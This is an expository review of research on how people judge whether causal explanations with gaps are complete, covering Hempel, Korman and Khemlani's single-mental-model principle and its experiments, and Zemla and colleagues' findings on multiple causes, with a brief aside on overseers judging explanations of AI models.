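# How people judge the completeness of explanations that leave causal gaps

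## What a causal gap is, and why completeness is hard to define

A causal explanation accounts for an event by naming what caused it. Every such explanation stops somewhere, and most leave things out along the way. Psychologists study how people decide that an explanation has gone far enough, while philosophers of science have doubted whether "far enough" has any clear meaning. This matters in practice to anyone who has to act on someone else's explanation, including, in recent years, explanations of what AI systems do.

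Korman and Khemlani's *How people detect incomplete explanations* begins with a hiker who starts to sneeze in the woods. Being outside caused the hiker to breathe in pollen, and breathing in pollen caused the sneezing. This explanation may well seem complete, but a reader can still ask why the hiker was outside, and the answer (a free afternoon, say) invites the same question again. Being outside is the root cause, which means the explanation gives no further cause for it. Every finite explanation that isn't circular has at least one root cause. So if an unexplained root cause were enough to make an explanation incomplete, every explanation would be incomplete, and the term would not distinguish one explanation from another.

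### The objection that no explanation is complete

Some philosophers have accepted roughly that conclusion. Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to show, from general laws and particular facts, that one should have expected it. In *Two Models of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel (1962) asked what it would take to completely explain a concrete event, such as the destruction of Pompeii. The explanation would have to account for every aspect of the event. Hempel called the notion of a complete explanation of a concrete event "self-defeating", because such an event has infinitely many aspects and no finite set of statements can cover them all.

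Hempel returned to the case at greater length three years later, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. He wrote that a full description of the eruption of Vesuvius would have to give the path of the lava and its temperature at every point, the fate of every person and animal caught in it, the fact that a museum in Naples displays the remains of certain victims, and even the literature about the eruption. He saw no satisfactory way to separate out the facts that do not belong to the event. He also rejected the idea of an explanation that explains every fact and law it relies on, because it leads to an infinite regress. Asking why the hiker was outside is a small instance of this regress.

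Leibniz once remarked that the Duchess Sophie of Hanover always wanted to know the reason why behind the reason why. In *Satisfying Reason*, Rescher (1995) holds that this desire is how rationality works, but that reason also tells us to accept the best we can do as good enough. Because of "the finitude of human intellect" (quoted in Korman and Khemlani), he does not equate an explanation's adequacy with its completeness.

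Korman and Khemlani present both men as sceptics about completeness, but they overstate Hempel's scepticism. They say he attributed infinitely many aspects to an explanation, when he attributed them to an event. More importantly, Hempel accepted that an explanation can be complete once a sentence states what needs explaining. By his standard, an explanation that implies the sentence is complete. One can therefore completely explain that the hiker sneezed at noon, provided one spells out the laws involved, but one cannot explain every detail of the sneeze.

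The objection rules out only an explanation to which nobody could add anything. People can still judge one explanation more complete than another, and they do so readily. Korman and Khemlani asked participants to rate short explanations from "definitely incomplete" to "definitely complete", and the ratings differed reliably with how the causes were connected. They also describe a study by Miyake (1986) in which people trying to explain how a sewing machine works alternated between feeling that they understood it and feeling that their account needed more. Something in an explanation, or in the person reading it, must prompt such changes, and the obvious candidate is a gap.

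### Three ways to leave something out

A causal gap is a causal step or link that an explanation needs but does not specify. Much of the disagreement about completeness is about what "needs" means here. *New theory on explanatory completeness*, a post that summarises later work by Korman and Khemlani, similarly defines a gap as an unspecified causal relation anywhere within an explanation. By either definition, the hiker's reason for going out is not a gap, because it comes before the start of the explanation.

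Suppose the pollen irritated the lining of the hiker's nose, and the irritation set off the sneezing. Suppose the hiker also had a mild cold, which had already made the nose sensitive. Someone explaining the sneezing could then leave things out in quite different ways.

One version reads: "Being outside caused the hiker to breathe in pollen. Irritation in the nose caused the sneezing." Both statements are true, but the text doesn't link the pollen to the irritation. This is a marked gap, meaning that readers can see it in the text. An explainer can also mark a gap by admitting it, for instance by saying that the pollen "somehow" led to the sneezing. Readers can find such gaps when the task calls for it. *Explanatory Completeness*, an abstract covering three experiments, reports that participants who had to choose relevant questions about chains of events could detect the breaks in them.

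Another version is "Being outside caused the hiker to breathe in pollen, and breathing in pollen caused the sneezing." This version has a skipped step. It omits the irritation and links breathing in pollen directly to the sneezing, so it still reads as connected. It is also almost word for word the explanation that seemed complete at the outset. Hempel regarded omissions of this general kind as harmless. When we say that a lump of butter melted because somebody put it into a hot frying pan, we take certain laws and facts for granted, and he compared this to a mathematician leaving out steps that readers could supply. The comparison holds only if readers can supply the missing steps.

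Skipped steps are also hard to count. Nerve signals and muscle contractions come between the irritation and the sneeze, and each of these could be divided into smaller steps. The number of steps an explanation skips therefore depends on how detailed it ought to be, and the explanation itself does not determine that.

The pollen story also leaves out the cold, a separate cause of the sneezing. This omission is hard to notice because it doesn't break any link in the chain from pollen to sneezing. In *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh studied this kind of omission separately from omissions along a single path. In one experiment they removed a cause together with its whole path, for example by deleting ageing from a diagram of why hair turns grey. In the other they removed a single cause from a longer chain, in diagrams of processes such as how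 earthquakes form. Only removing a whole path changed how readers rated the diagrams, which is reason enough to distinguish the two kinds of omission.

### Chains, common causes and common effects

The same events can also be arranged in different ways. In a causal chain, each event causes the next. For example, being outside causes someone to breathe in pollen, which causes sneezing. In a common cause, one event has two effects. In Korman and Khemlani's example, being outside caused both sneezing and frostbite. In a common effect, two events each cause a third, as when being outside and having a cold both cause sneezing.

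These arrangements are useful in experiments because each has three events and two arrows. If people rate one as more complete than another, the number of causal statements cannot be the reason. Korman and Khemlani expected people to rate chains as more complete than the other arrangements because, on their theory, only a chain fits into one mental model.

Common-cause and common-effect explanations much less clearly contain a causal gap. Separate causes do not need a link between them to be causes, so listing them without one does not by itself leave anything out. A reader who learns that both the outing and the cold caused the sneezing might still wonder whether either would have been enough alone, or how the two combined. For the hiker with a cold, the common-effect explanation names a real cause that the chain about pollen omits, yet a reader could reasonably find the chain more complete.

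### Perceived and measured completeness

Completeness needs two definitions here. Perceived completeness is how complete a reader says an explanation is. Measured completeness is how much of the causal process behind the outcome the explanation includes, as tested by intervention or prediction.

Hempel tells a newspaper story that illustrates this difference, though he used it to make another point. A man was puzzled that his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The set stood directly under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut the heating off. Hempel observes that people may be satisfied with such an explanation whether or not they know how a thermostat works. Two people could then give the explanation the same rating even though one understood far more of the mechanism. One could test the explanation itself by moving the television across the room and seeing whether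 the house stayed warm, and the result would not depend on how satisfied anyone felt.

Perceived completeness is also distinct from several other judgments people make about explanations. Truth is the easiest to separate from it. If the hike took place in midwinter, with no pollen in the air, the two sentences about pollen would be false but just as well connected. Satisfaction is a reader's sense of having had enough, and a reader can feel satisfied without understanding the mechanism, as in the television example.

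Quality is harder to separate from completeness, because people tend to think worse of an explanation in which they see gaps. Korman and Khemlani cite a correlation of −0.65 between how incomplete people judged everyday explanations to be and how good they judged them. That relation is strong but leaves plenty of room for exceptions, some of which come from the number of causes. *Plural Causes*, a study of explanations that cite several causes, found that naming more causes did not always make an explanation better, although each one makes the description fuller. A long list can mislead people about what the outcome depended on. Other common ratings don't always move together either. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* reports that a full account of the mechanism affected ratings of an explanation more than ratings of causal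 strength, while how regularly cause and effect occur together affected ratings of causal strength more. Experimenters who want to measure perceived completeness should therefore ask about it directly.

Korman and Khemlani's example of a good but incomplete explanation comes from astronomy. The Kuiper belt is a region of small icy bodies beyond Neptune, and some of the most distant have elongated orbits that seem to cluster in one direction. *The orbit of Planet Nine* (2021) attributes the clustering to an unseen giant planet on a tilted, elongated orbit. *A Pan-STARRS1 Search for Planet Nine* (2024) notes that the same planet could also explain other oddities, including bodies that orbit the Sun backwards. *Generation of Low-Inclination, Neptune-Crossing TNOs by Planet Nine* (Batygin, Morbidelli and colleagues, 2024) adds a group of objects whose orbits cross Neptune's. The explanation is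 good because one cause covers so many observations, but it was still unconfirmed when the two 2024 papers appeared. The Pan-STARRS1 search found no candidate, and Batygin and colleagues described the planet as undetected.

Korman and Khemlani mention two missing details: the planet's composition and how it affects its nearest neighbours. The composition seems a poor choice, because gravity depends on mass and the explanation hardly needs to specify whether the planet is made of rock or ice. The simulations of Batygin and colleagues also partly describe how the planet would act on other bodies. The planet's exact orbit is a better candidate, because the planet's effects depend on it and *The orbit of Planet Nine* was still trying to determine it. People can agree that this explanation lacks something and still dispute what it lacks, so calling it "incomplete" tells a reader little about what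 is missing.

### Explanations of AI models

A language model is an AI system that produces text piece by piece, using what it has learned from a vast amount of writing about what tends to follow what. Nobody wrote the rules that lead it to a particular answer, so even the people who built it have to work out why it behaves as it does. An interpretability explanation is an account of which internal parts of a model produce a given behaviour. Researchers can test it much as they would test the story about the television, by altering a part and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A self-report is a model's own account of its reasoning, written before or after its answer. The faithfulness of either account is how accurately it reflects what actually produced the behaviour.

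An overseer is a person who must decide, partly from such explanations, whether to rely on a model or its output. Overseers can always consult their own sense of whether an explanation is complete, but measured completeness requires an experiment that someone else may not have run. Participants in Korman and Khemlani's study judged invented entities, and participants in Kleinberg and colleagues' study judged diagrams on topics such as earthquakes and grey hair. Any conclusion about overseers is therefore an inference that these experiments did not test.

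### Four accounts of the judgement

There are four accounts of what people respond to when they call an explanation complete. Korman and Khemlani propose that an explanation seems complete when it fits into one mental model, a mental representation of one possible course of events that has the same structure as the events themselves. A rival account holds that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. A third holds that people fill in missing steps from what they already know. Kleinberg and colleagues tentatively use this to explain why leaving a step out of a familiar causal path did not change readers' ratings, whereas leaving out a whole cause that readers expected to see lowered them. A fourth account, with roots in philosophy, including Hempel's, holds that completeness depends on the question asked, so the same explanation may be a complete answer to one question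 but not to another.

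## The view that a complete explanation fits in one mental model

Korman and Khemlani based their account of completeness on a broader theory that people reason by imagining situations and noting what is true in them. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed the basic idea in the 1940s, and Philip Johnson-Laird and his colleagues have since applied it to logic, space, time and causation. The account of completeness depends on the part about causation, particularly on how many situations a reader has to imagine to understand a causal statement.

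### What "A causes B" means

Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Causal reasoning with mental models*, start from three assumptions. A mental model represents a possibility, or one way things could go. It is iconic, meaning that its structure matches the structure of what it represents, so a model of two successive events has two parts in the same order. It includes only what is true in that possibility.

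Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird, in *Naive causality*, proposed that "A causes B" corresponds to three possibilities. If "going outside causes sneezing" is true, someone may go outside and sneeze, stay indoors and sneeze anyway, perhaps because of a cold, or stay indoors and not sneeze. The statement rules out only going outside and not sneezing. People asked to list what such a statement allows have tended to give either these three possibilities or the two that remain if nothing else can produce the effect.

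On this reading, a cause always brings about its effect. Some psychologists disagree, holding that "A causes B" means only that A makes B more likely. Khemlani and colleagues reply that people treat a single counterexample as enough to refute a causal claim. In several experiments, participants had to say what evidence would refute statements such as the claim that a certain diet causes people with a certain metabolism to lose weight. Every participant chose a single observation more often than not. One objection is that people still accept "cars cause accidents" however many journeys end without an accident. Khemlani and colleagues answer that people tolerate these exceptions because of the form of the sentence, not because it is about causation, since people also still accept "cars have radios" after finding a car without one.

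People rarely work through all three possibilities. By default they think only of the one in which the cause happens and the effect follows, and thinking of the others takes effort. This saves memory but should produce mistakes, and Khemlani and colleagues describe a puzzle that seems to show them. Exactly one of two statements is true: marrying Evelyn will cause Vivien to relax, or not marrying Evelyn will cause Vivien to relax. Vivien will definitely marry Evelyn. Will Vivien relax?

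Most participants said yes, and the rest said that it was impossible to know. According to the theory, the answer is no. A causal statement is false only when the cause occurs without the effect, so if the statement about not marrying were false, Vivien would not be marrying Evelyn. The statement about marrying must therefore be the false one, so Vivien marries Evelyn and does not relax. Participants who said yes had apparently pictured each statement as true but never as false. However, someone who denies that marriage will cause Vivien to relax does not necessarily mean that Vivien will stay tense, and on that ordinary reading "impossible to know" is a sensible answer.

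### How two links become one model

The explanation of the hiker's sneezing has two sentences. On reading that being outside caused the hiker to breathe in pollen, a reader builds a model with two events, being outside and then breathing in pollen. The next sentence, that breathing in pollen caused the sneezing, begins with an event that the model already contains. The reader can therefore add the sneezing to the end, which gives one sequence:

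outside → breathing in pollen → sneezing

The reader can now scan the sequence in either direction and see that the hiker sneezed after going outside, although neither sentence directly connects those two events.

Khemlani and colleagues briefly describe unpublished studies which suggest that people do connect events in this way. Some participants read that David put a book on a shelf, the shelf collapsed and a vase broke. Others read that Robert heard a creak in a closet, a tap dripped and the lawn sprinklers started. When the first group then learned that David had not put a book on the shelf, only 30% still believed that the vase broke. When the second group learned that Robert had not heard a creak, all of them still believed that the sprinklers started. Doubt about the first event spread to the later ones only when people could see the events as a causal chain. The text about David never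 mentions a cause, so readers supplied the links from what they knew about shelves and vases. This is a difficulty for a theory meant to predict from a text's structure where readers will notice a gap.

Merging may also be less automatic than the theory implies. Anyone who accepts that A always causes B and that B always causes C ought to accept that A always causes C. Johnson and Ahn tested whether people do in *Causal networks or causal islands?*. They argue from cases in which people don't that we store our knowledge of mechanisms in fairly separate chunks, or islands. In the hiker example, a free afternoon caused the hiker to go outside, and going outside led to the sneezing, but it sounds odd to say that the free afternoon caused the sneezing. If two links belong to different islands, a reader might not merge them even when they share an event.

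In the version with a marked gap, which never links the pollen to the irritation, the two sentences share no event. The reader builds one model for each and has nothing to join them with:

outside → breathing in pollen

irritation → sneezing

*New theory on explanatory completeness* gives the general form of an incomplete explanation as "A causes X and B causes C". A reader must hold two mental models at once, which is harder than holding one, and the extra effort could alert the reader that something is missing.

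### The principle of explanatory completeness

Korman and Khemlani's principle of explanatory completeness defines a complete causal explanation as a mental model of a single possibility. The model contains one or more causes and one or more effects, and one of the effects is the event to be explained. An explanation that refers to two or more such models is incomplete.

This principle avoids the regress that troubled Hempel because it does not require a cause for the first event in a chain. The explanation of the sneezing can be complete without saying why the hiker was outside. That cause is not needed because completeness, on this principle, depends on what goes on in the reader's mind, so the principle has no bearing on measured completeness.

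The principle leads to several predictions. People should rate explanations with a gap as less complete than those without one. When they make up their own explanations, they should tend to produce ones that fit a single model. They should also rate causal chains as more complete than common causes or common effects. Korman and Khemlani tested this last prediction most directly.

That last prediction needs an argument, because a common effect does not look like two disconnected stories. Their example is "Being outside caused sneezing and having a cold caused sneezing." They say that readers need one model in which being outside leads to sneezing and another in which a cold does, because a single model would represent the two causes as producing the sneezing together, which the sentence doesn't claim. They also assign one model to each effect of a common cause, as when being outside causes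 both sneezing and frostbite. They allow that some readers will use background knowledge to reconcile the two models.

This is the weakest step in the theory. Each of three events can happen or not happen, which makes eight combinations. A causal chain allows four of them, and a common cause or a common effect allows five. All three arrangements allow the combination in which every event happens. A reader could therefore represent the common cause with one model, in which the hiker goes outside and then both sneezes and gets frostbite. That model would be iconic too, since the real cause also branches. The principle allows a single model to contain several causes and several effects. Korman and Khemlani need to explain why readers don't build the branching model, but they don't do so for common causes.

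Their argument is stronger for general statements. "Being outside causes sneezing and being outside causes frostbite" could easily describe different occasions, one in June and one in January, and then two models seem natural. Their experiments used general statements like this one, although the examples they use to motivate the theory describe particular events.

### Questions about broken chains

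Their earliest evidence came from the 2017 experiments in which people chose questions about chains of events and detected breaks in them. The abstract *Explanatory Completeness* also reports preliminary data suggesting that participants judged the broken chains less complete, but it gives no ratings, error rates or numbers of participants.

Many participants also chose to ask about the first event in the chain. Korman and Khemlani took this to mean that people see such events as incomplete in themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the principle they published a year later, which counts an unbroken chain as complete whatever caused its first event. Perhaps the task encouraged these questions, since someone who has to choose a question about an unbroken chain may well pick the only event in it that has no cause, without thinking any worse of the explanation.

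The later ratings give some support to that milder reading. In both 2018 experiments, common effects scored higher than common causes, even though common effects contain two unexplained causes and the other arrangements contain one. If unexplained first events made explanations seem incomplete, common effects should have scored worst.

### The ratings from 2018

In the first of the two 2018 experiments, Korman and Khemlani recruited 51 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Participants imagined that they were teachers evaluating students' explanations of why an event, C, took place. They gave their ratings on a slider from 1 ("definitely incomplete") to 5 ("definitely complete").

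The explanations concerned things that don't exist, so participants could not bring any prior knowledge of them to the task. One was the "Zindo", supposedly a mechanical device used in factories. A student might explain why it narrows an aperture by saying that releasing a valve causes the Zindo to engage a pump, which causes it to narrow the aperture. Other sets of materials came from nature, biology and social life. A computer randomly assigned the behaviours to positions A, B and C, so the valve might be a cause for one participant and the outcome for another, and no particular pairing of behaviours could consistently favour one arrangement. Because the things were invented, nobody could say how much of the real mechanism an explanation contained, so the ratings measure only perceived completeness.

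After two practice trials, each participant rated eight explanations in random order: two chains with two links each, two single links ("A causes C"), two common causes and two common effects. The second experiment had 50 participants and used the same procedure without the single links. Half of its explanations were chains, a quarter were common causes and a quarter were common effects. Korman and Khemlani preregistered their predictions for it. The mean ratings were as follows.

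| Explanation of C | Models it should need | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain: A causes B, B causes C | 1 | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| Common effect: A causes C, B causes C | 2 | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| Common cause: A causes B, A causes C | 2 | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| One link: A causes C | 1 | 2.71 | not included |

In the first experiment's main comparison, explanations that should need one model averaged 3.13 and those that should need two averaged 2.93, a difference that was not statistically reliable (p = .13). The single links had pulled down the one-model average. When Korman and Khemlani looked only at explanations with two links, chains scored reliably higher than common causes (p < .0001) and common effects (p = .008). Narrowing the comparison was a reasonable way to deal with a fault they had found in their design, but it makes the second experiment the better test.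 There, chains again scored higher than common causes (p = .001) and common effects (p = .04). The type of explanation also predicted the ratings in a further analysis that allowed for differences between participants and sets of materials.

The three arrangements came out in the same order in both experiments, with similar distances between them. Chains scored higher than common causes by 0.72 points in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second, and higher than common effects by 0.54 and 0.43. The evidence on common effects is weaker, since a p-value of .04 from 50 people is not much support for a theory.

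These differences are modest on a scale from 1 to 5. Korman and Khemlani report an effect size for each comparison, which they label Cliff's delta, a measure from −1 to 1 of how far two sets of ratings overlap. Their values for the comparisons between chains and the other two arrangements are 0.72, 0.54, 0.62 and 0.43, exactly the differences between the means. A true Cliff's delta would be unlikely to match the raw difference every time, so the figures are probably mislabelled raw differences, which makes them poor evidence of large effects.

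All the means also lie close to 3, the middle of the scale. In the second experiment, the average rating was about a quarter of a point above the midpoint for the supposedly complete explanations and less than half a point below it for the supposedly incomplete ones. A mean near the middle could come from a split between people who found an explanation complete and people who didn't, or from most people having no strong opinion about Zindos. In either case, the results support a claim about which explanations seem more complete than others, but they don't show that fitting into one model is enough to make people call an explanation complete, which is how the principle defines the word.

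People may have rated each explanation partly by comparing it with the others they read in the same session. Chains, common causes and common effects all scored 0.19 to 0.30 points lower in the second experiment, which left out the poorly rated single links. Two different groups of about 50 people could differ by that much anyway. But people who don't already know how a Zindo works have little to judge an explanation against except the others they have just read.

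### Why a single link scored so low

Participants rated the completeness of a single link at 2.71, which was 0.85 points below the two-link chain (p < .0001) and not reliably different from the arrangements that should need two models (p = .11). This conflicts with the view, because a single link fits easily into one mental model. It has a cause and an effect, and the effect is the event to be explained, which is all the definition requires.

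Korman and Khemlani acknowledge that this ran counter to their principle. They reply in part that the design was unbalanced, because only the one-model group contained short explanations. That accounts for the failed overall comparison, but not for why people rated the short explanations so low. To explain the low ratings, they turn to earlier work on what people look for in an explanation. Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) found that people rate a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone, and the cause alone as more probable than the effect alone. In one problem about a package that has not arrived, people rated "The package went astray because it had the wrong address" as more probable than "The package went astray."

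People who answer this way commit the conjunction fallacy, since two things can't be more likely to have happened together than either is to have happened at all. Khemlani and colleagues give a similar case in which someone pulls a trigger and the gun doesn't fire. People thought the explanation that someone had unloaded the gun and so it had no bullets was more probable than either part of it by itself. Korman and Khemlani conclude from such findings that their principle has a boundary condition: an explanation that gives only one cause should count as incomplete.

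The parallel is suggestive but limited. Participants in the package study rated how probable an explanation was, and a person can think an explanation improbable without finding it incomplete. Korman and Khemlani also added the boundary condition as an exception after seeing the result. Their original definition covers an explanation with one cause and one effect. The second experiment corrected the imbalance by leaving out single links, so it could not test the exception.

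Answer length may explain part of the result. In the teaching scenario, a teacher who has just read several two-sentence answers may mark down a one-sentence answer because it looks short. Length can't explain all of it, since common causes are as long as chains but scored not much better than single links.

### A rival explanation of the same ratings

The package example suggests a simpler account of all the ratings. A wrong address sends the package astray, so it never arrives. The explanation that people preferred is a two-link chain that gives a cause for the cause. In the 2018 experiments, only the two-link chain, in which A causes B and B causes C, had this feature. In a common effect or a single link, no cause of C has a cause of its own.

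The same is true of a common cause, which resembles a single link even more closely. The student was supposed to explain why C happened, and "A causes B and A causes C" gives one cause of C plus an irrelevant statement about B. If the question is why the Zindo narrows an aperture, it doesn't help to learn that the valve also starts a pump. Common causes scored 2.84, about the same as single links at 2.71.

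Participants may therefore have judged explanations by whether they went back at least two steps from the outcome. That test would separate the chains from everything else in the first experiment, including single links, without counting mental models or adding a boundary condition. Korman and Khemlani can still say that common causes and common effects fail because they need two models, and that single links fail because they are too shallow, but this account uses two reasons where one seems to be enough.

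A further experiment could tell these accounts apart. Suppose a student writes that A causes B, B causes C, and D also causes C. If people judge completeness by depth, they should rate this explanation highly because it goes back two steps. The single-model principle predicts a lower rating than for the simple chain from A to B to C, because C is a common effect of B and D and so the explanation needs more than one model. The experiment would have to account for the possibility that people simply like explanations with more causes.

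People might also prefer two links more because they fill in the middle than because they go further back. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* defines a mechanism as a sequence of finer causal steps between a cause and its effect. By that definition, the two-link chain contains a simple mechanism, since the pump comes between the valve and the aperture, and a single link contains none. The experiments paired things with no obvious connection, such as raising twins and detecting an approaching tsunami early, and people rated an explanation as better when they had a detailed account of how one led to the other. They rated goodness, not completeness, so the results can't establish why single links did badly with the Zindo. But the results make it plausible that people who read "A causes C" about an unfamiliar device noticed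 that the mechanism was missing.

If so, single links pose a problem for the theory. Removing B from "A causes B and B causes C" and joining the remaining events gives "A causes C", which skips a step but still fits into one model. On the principle, nobody should mind the omission, but participants in the first experiment evidently did.

### Explanations with a real gap

The 2018 experiments tested a consequence of the theory using common causes and common effects, which have no missing link in the ordinary sense. They therefore did not test the case that makes the theory appealing, in which an explanation lacks a step it should have.

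Korman and Khemlani's 2020 paper in *Acta Psychologica* deals with explanations that have causal gaps. *New theory on explanatory completeness* reprints its abstract, which reports four experiments, though the post itself mentions five studies. Participants read some descriptions with a gap, in the form "A causes X and B causes C", and others that formed a chain. They preferred the descriptions that fit one mental model, both in tasks that asked about completeness explicitly and in tasks that required them to assess it implicitly. The abstract gives no ratings, percentages or sample sizes, and it doesn't explain what the implicit tasks involved.

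The implicit tasks could resolve one doubt about the 2018 ratings, which is that people who move a slider labelled "complete" may be working out what the experimenter means by the word. If people favour connected explanations even when nobody mentions completeness, the label probably does not cause the preference.

If the number of possibilities bothers people, a gap of this form should also bother them much more than the arrangements from 2018 do. "A causes X" and "B causes C" share no events, so each leaves three possibilities open whatever happens with the other, and together they leave nine. A common cause leaves five. The default models don't predict this difference, because a reader who holds one model for each statement has two in either case.

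Depth could also explain this result. "A causes X and B causes C" goes back only one step from C, just like a single link, and the sentence about X doesn't help to explain C unless the reader can connect X to B. To rule this out, an experimenter could put the gap further back. In "A causes X, B causes C, and C causes D", the explanation of D goes back two steps before reaching the gap. The principle implies that this should seem less complete than a plain chain from B to D. If people are content with two steps, the gap should make no difference to their judgments.

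### The case against causal networks

Korman and Khemlani name one main competitor to this view. Many psychologists think that people represent causes as a network, usually called a causal Bayesian network, in which points stand for events, arrows run from causes to effects, and numbers attached to the arrows record how likely each effect is given its causes. A theorist who favours networks could say that an explanation seems complete when it forms one connected network, and incomplete when it has separate pieces that the reader expects to be connected.

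Korman and Khemlani object that nobody had worked out this proposal in detail. Such a theory would have to explain how people keep several networks in mind, align them and compare them. More importantly, the proposal seems to predict the wrong results for the 2018 experiments. A chain, a common cause and a common effect are each a single connected network, so they should seem equally complete, but participants did not rate them equally.

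This is a good objection to a theory based only on whether everything is connected, but a weaker one to network theories in general. Someone who thinks in networks can see how many arrows lead back from the outcome as easily as whether the pieces join up, and a preference for two steps would then produce the observed order. Korman and Khemlani concede that other theories of causal reasoning could be adapted to yield their prediction. The gap studies don't decide the matter either, because "A causes X and B causes C" is two separate networks as well as two separate models, so both theories imply a low rating.

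The theories differ more clearly over effort. Korman and Khemlani hold that people notice incompleteness because several possibilities are harder to keep in mind than one. In 2014 Khemlani and colleagues wrote that researchers had confirmed the underlying prediction, that inferences get harder as the number of models grows, in other areas of reasoning but had not yet tested it for causes. The 2018 experiments don't test it either, because they measured neither time nor errors. If the theory is right, people should take longer or make more mistakes when drawing conclusions from a common cause than from a chain, and those who struggle most should also find the explanation least complete. A difference in ratings with no difference in effort would fit a preference for deeper explanations much better.

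All the experiments on the principle itself come from the two people who proposed it. No independent replication had been found by October 2026, though a small one could easily have been missed. The preference for chains over common causes has appeared in two samples, and the prediction was preregistered for the second. The proposed reason for this preference, that readers find it hard to hold a second mental model in mind, has not been tested directly.

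## The view that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable

Zemla, Sloman, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado proposed in 2017 that people want an explanation to include enough causes to bring the event about, so that it seems inevitable in hindsight. Suppose someone blames a hiker's sneezing on pollen alone. Pollen doesn't make everyone sneeze, so a reader may wonder why it had that effect this time, and it helps to learn that the hiker also had a cold.

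On this view, people judge an explanation by whether its causes seem sufficient to produce the outcome. A marked gap between pollen and sneezing is a fault because people can't tell whether the pollen was enough to cause the sneezing without knowing how it did so. A chain with no gaps can also fall short if its first event doesn't usually lead to the outcome. Adding a second, separate cause can improve an explanation, whereas Korman and Khemlani's theory predicts that it would make the explanation less complete.

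Suppose pollen alone would make this hiker sneeze on 60% of outings and a cold alone on 50%, and the two work independently. When both are present, both fail 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, so the probability of sneezing is 80%. More causes of this kind can only raise it. But an explanation with more causes also requires more to be true. If there is pollen on half of all days and the hiker has a cold on one day in ten, both are present on only about one day in twenty. People therefore have a reason to want more causes when they ask whether the causes would have been enough, but fewer when they ask whether the causes were present.

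### Everyday explanations from Reddit

Zemla and colleagues thought psychologists had relied too heavily on short, artificial explanations, many of which contain a single causal link. So they took theirs from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain answers to difficult questions. They chose eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy, with three answers to each. Each of 235 participants read one answer and rated how good an explanation it was, then rated 20 other attributes, such as whether it had gaps. The researchers also drew a causal diagram of each answer and counted its root causes.

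| Feature of the explanation | Correlation with rated quality |
|---|---|
| Its parts fit together (internal coherence) | 0.82 |
| It is well expressed | 0.79 |
| It has gaps | −0.65 |
| Number of root causes | 0.64 |
| Number of words | 0.60 |
| It is complex | 0.49 |
| It fits what the reader already knows | 0.47 |
| Average number of steps from root cause to outcome | 0.08 |

Zemla and colleagues expected people to prefer simple explanations, so they were surprised that more complex answers tended to get higher ratings. They counted the root causes in each answer to find out whether this correlation reflected the number of mechanisms, and they correctly predicted that answers with more root causes would get higher ratings. The correlation between root causes and ratings hardly changed when they allowed for the possibility that answers with more causes also explained more effects.

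The Zindo ratings seemed to show that people want an explanation to go back at least two steps. But as the last row shows, going back further made no detectable difference among the Reddit answers. Perhaps most of these answers already went back two steps and readers didn't care about a third, but the result doesn't support the idea that people judge everyday explanations mainly by depth.

The study by Zemla and colleagues gives only qualified support to the idea that people judge explanations by the number of causes. Its correlations rest on 24 explanations, with about ten raters for each. Good writers may also be good at finding causes, and once the analysis included how well expressed an answer was, the contribution of root causes was no longer statistically reliable (p = .08). The highest correlation was for how well the parts of an explanation fit together, which is closer to what Korman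 and Khemlani would predict. The ratings did not include how likely the outcome seemed given the causes, and Zemla and colleagues proposed inevitability as a reason for the preference for more causes only after they had found that preference.

### One mechanism or two

To deal with the problem of correlation, Zemla and colleagues ran a second experiment that controlled the number of mechanisms. They wrote two explanations for each of six questions and made a third by joining them. One question was why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. The first explanation was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people. The second was that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine for having another child.

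Each of 90 participants read one version per question. The combined version scored reliably higher than the average of the two separate ones for all six questions, and 75 participants rated the combined explanations they read higher on average than the others. But a combined version could beat the average just by including a good explanation alongside a weak one, so a stricter comparison is with the better of the two separate explanations. On that comparison, the combined version was reliably better for three questions and nearly so for a fourth (p = .07), with little sign of a difference for the other two.

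Joining two explanations also makes the text longer, and participants rated the combined versions as more detailed for every question, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for more causes from a preference for more information. It needed a version that described one mechanism at twice the length.

A commentator in the Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* suggests a simpler reason for wanting several causes, which is that participants had merely learned that events like these tend to have several. The experiment partly supports this. Before reading any explanation, participants rated how many mechanisms a good answer should include, and their averages ranged from 3.8 to 5.7 on a scale from 1 (a single mechanism) to 7 (many). But most of the combined explanations included more than participants had asked for, and none scored worse than either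 of its parts. Participants' expectations can explain why one mechanism seemed too few to them, but not why they never seemed to find an explanation overloaded.

One reason given for China's growing population, falling mortality, was doubtful because the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. Zemla and colleagues suggest that readers who aren't asked whether a cause is real may assume it is and consider only what would follow from it. This is too strong as a general claim, because in the Reddit study how true an explanation seemed was one of the six attributes that most reliably predicted its quality. It may hold for readers who have no reason to doubt what they are told.

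Better evidence that people care about sufficiency comes from cases where an effect occurs on one occasion but not on another. According to *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, people in these cases prefer to cite the combination of factors that is enough to produce the effect, rather than only the factor that differs. For example, if two hikers breathe in pollen and only the one with a cold sneezes, people would tend to cite both the pollen and the cold. Naming the cold alone leaves out a condition that the sneeze needed, so the preference is not just for a longer list.

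*Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations* (Zemla et al., 2023) reports five further experiments, which found that people are less inclined to favour explanations with few causes when the explanations describe mechanisms. The proposed reason is that more causes bring more causal relations, which leave more room to describe how things work and so give readers a greater sense of understanding. This differs from making the outcome seem inevitable, since an account of how pollen irritates the nose may help a reader understand a sneeze without making the sneeze any more likely. The sense of understanding may also be partly an illusion. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, list the 2023 experiments among studies that found ways to weaken the preference for simple explanations, but note that such factors rarely reverse it.

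### When people prefer fewer causes

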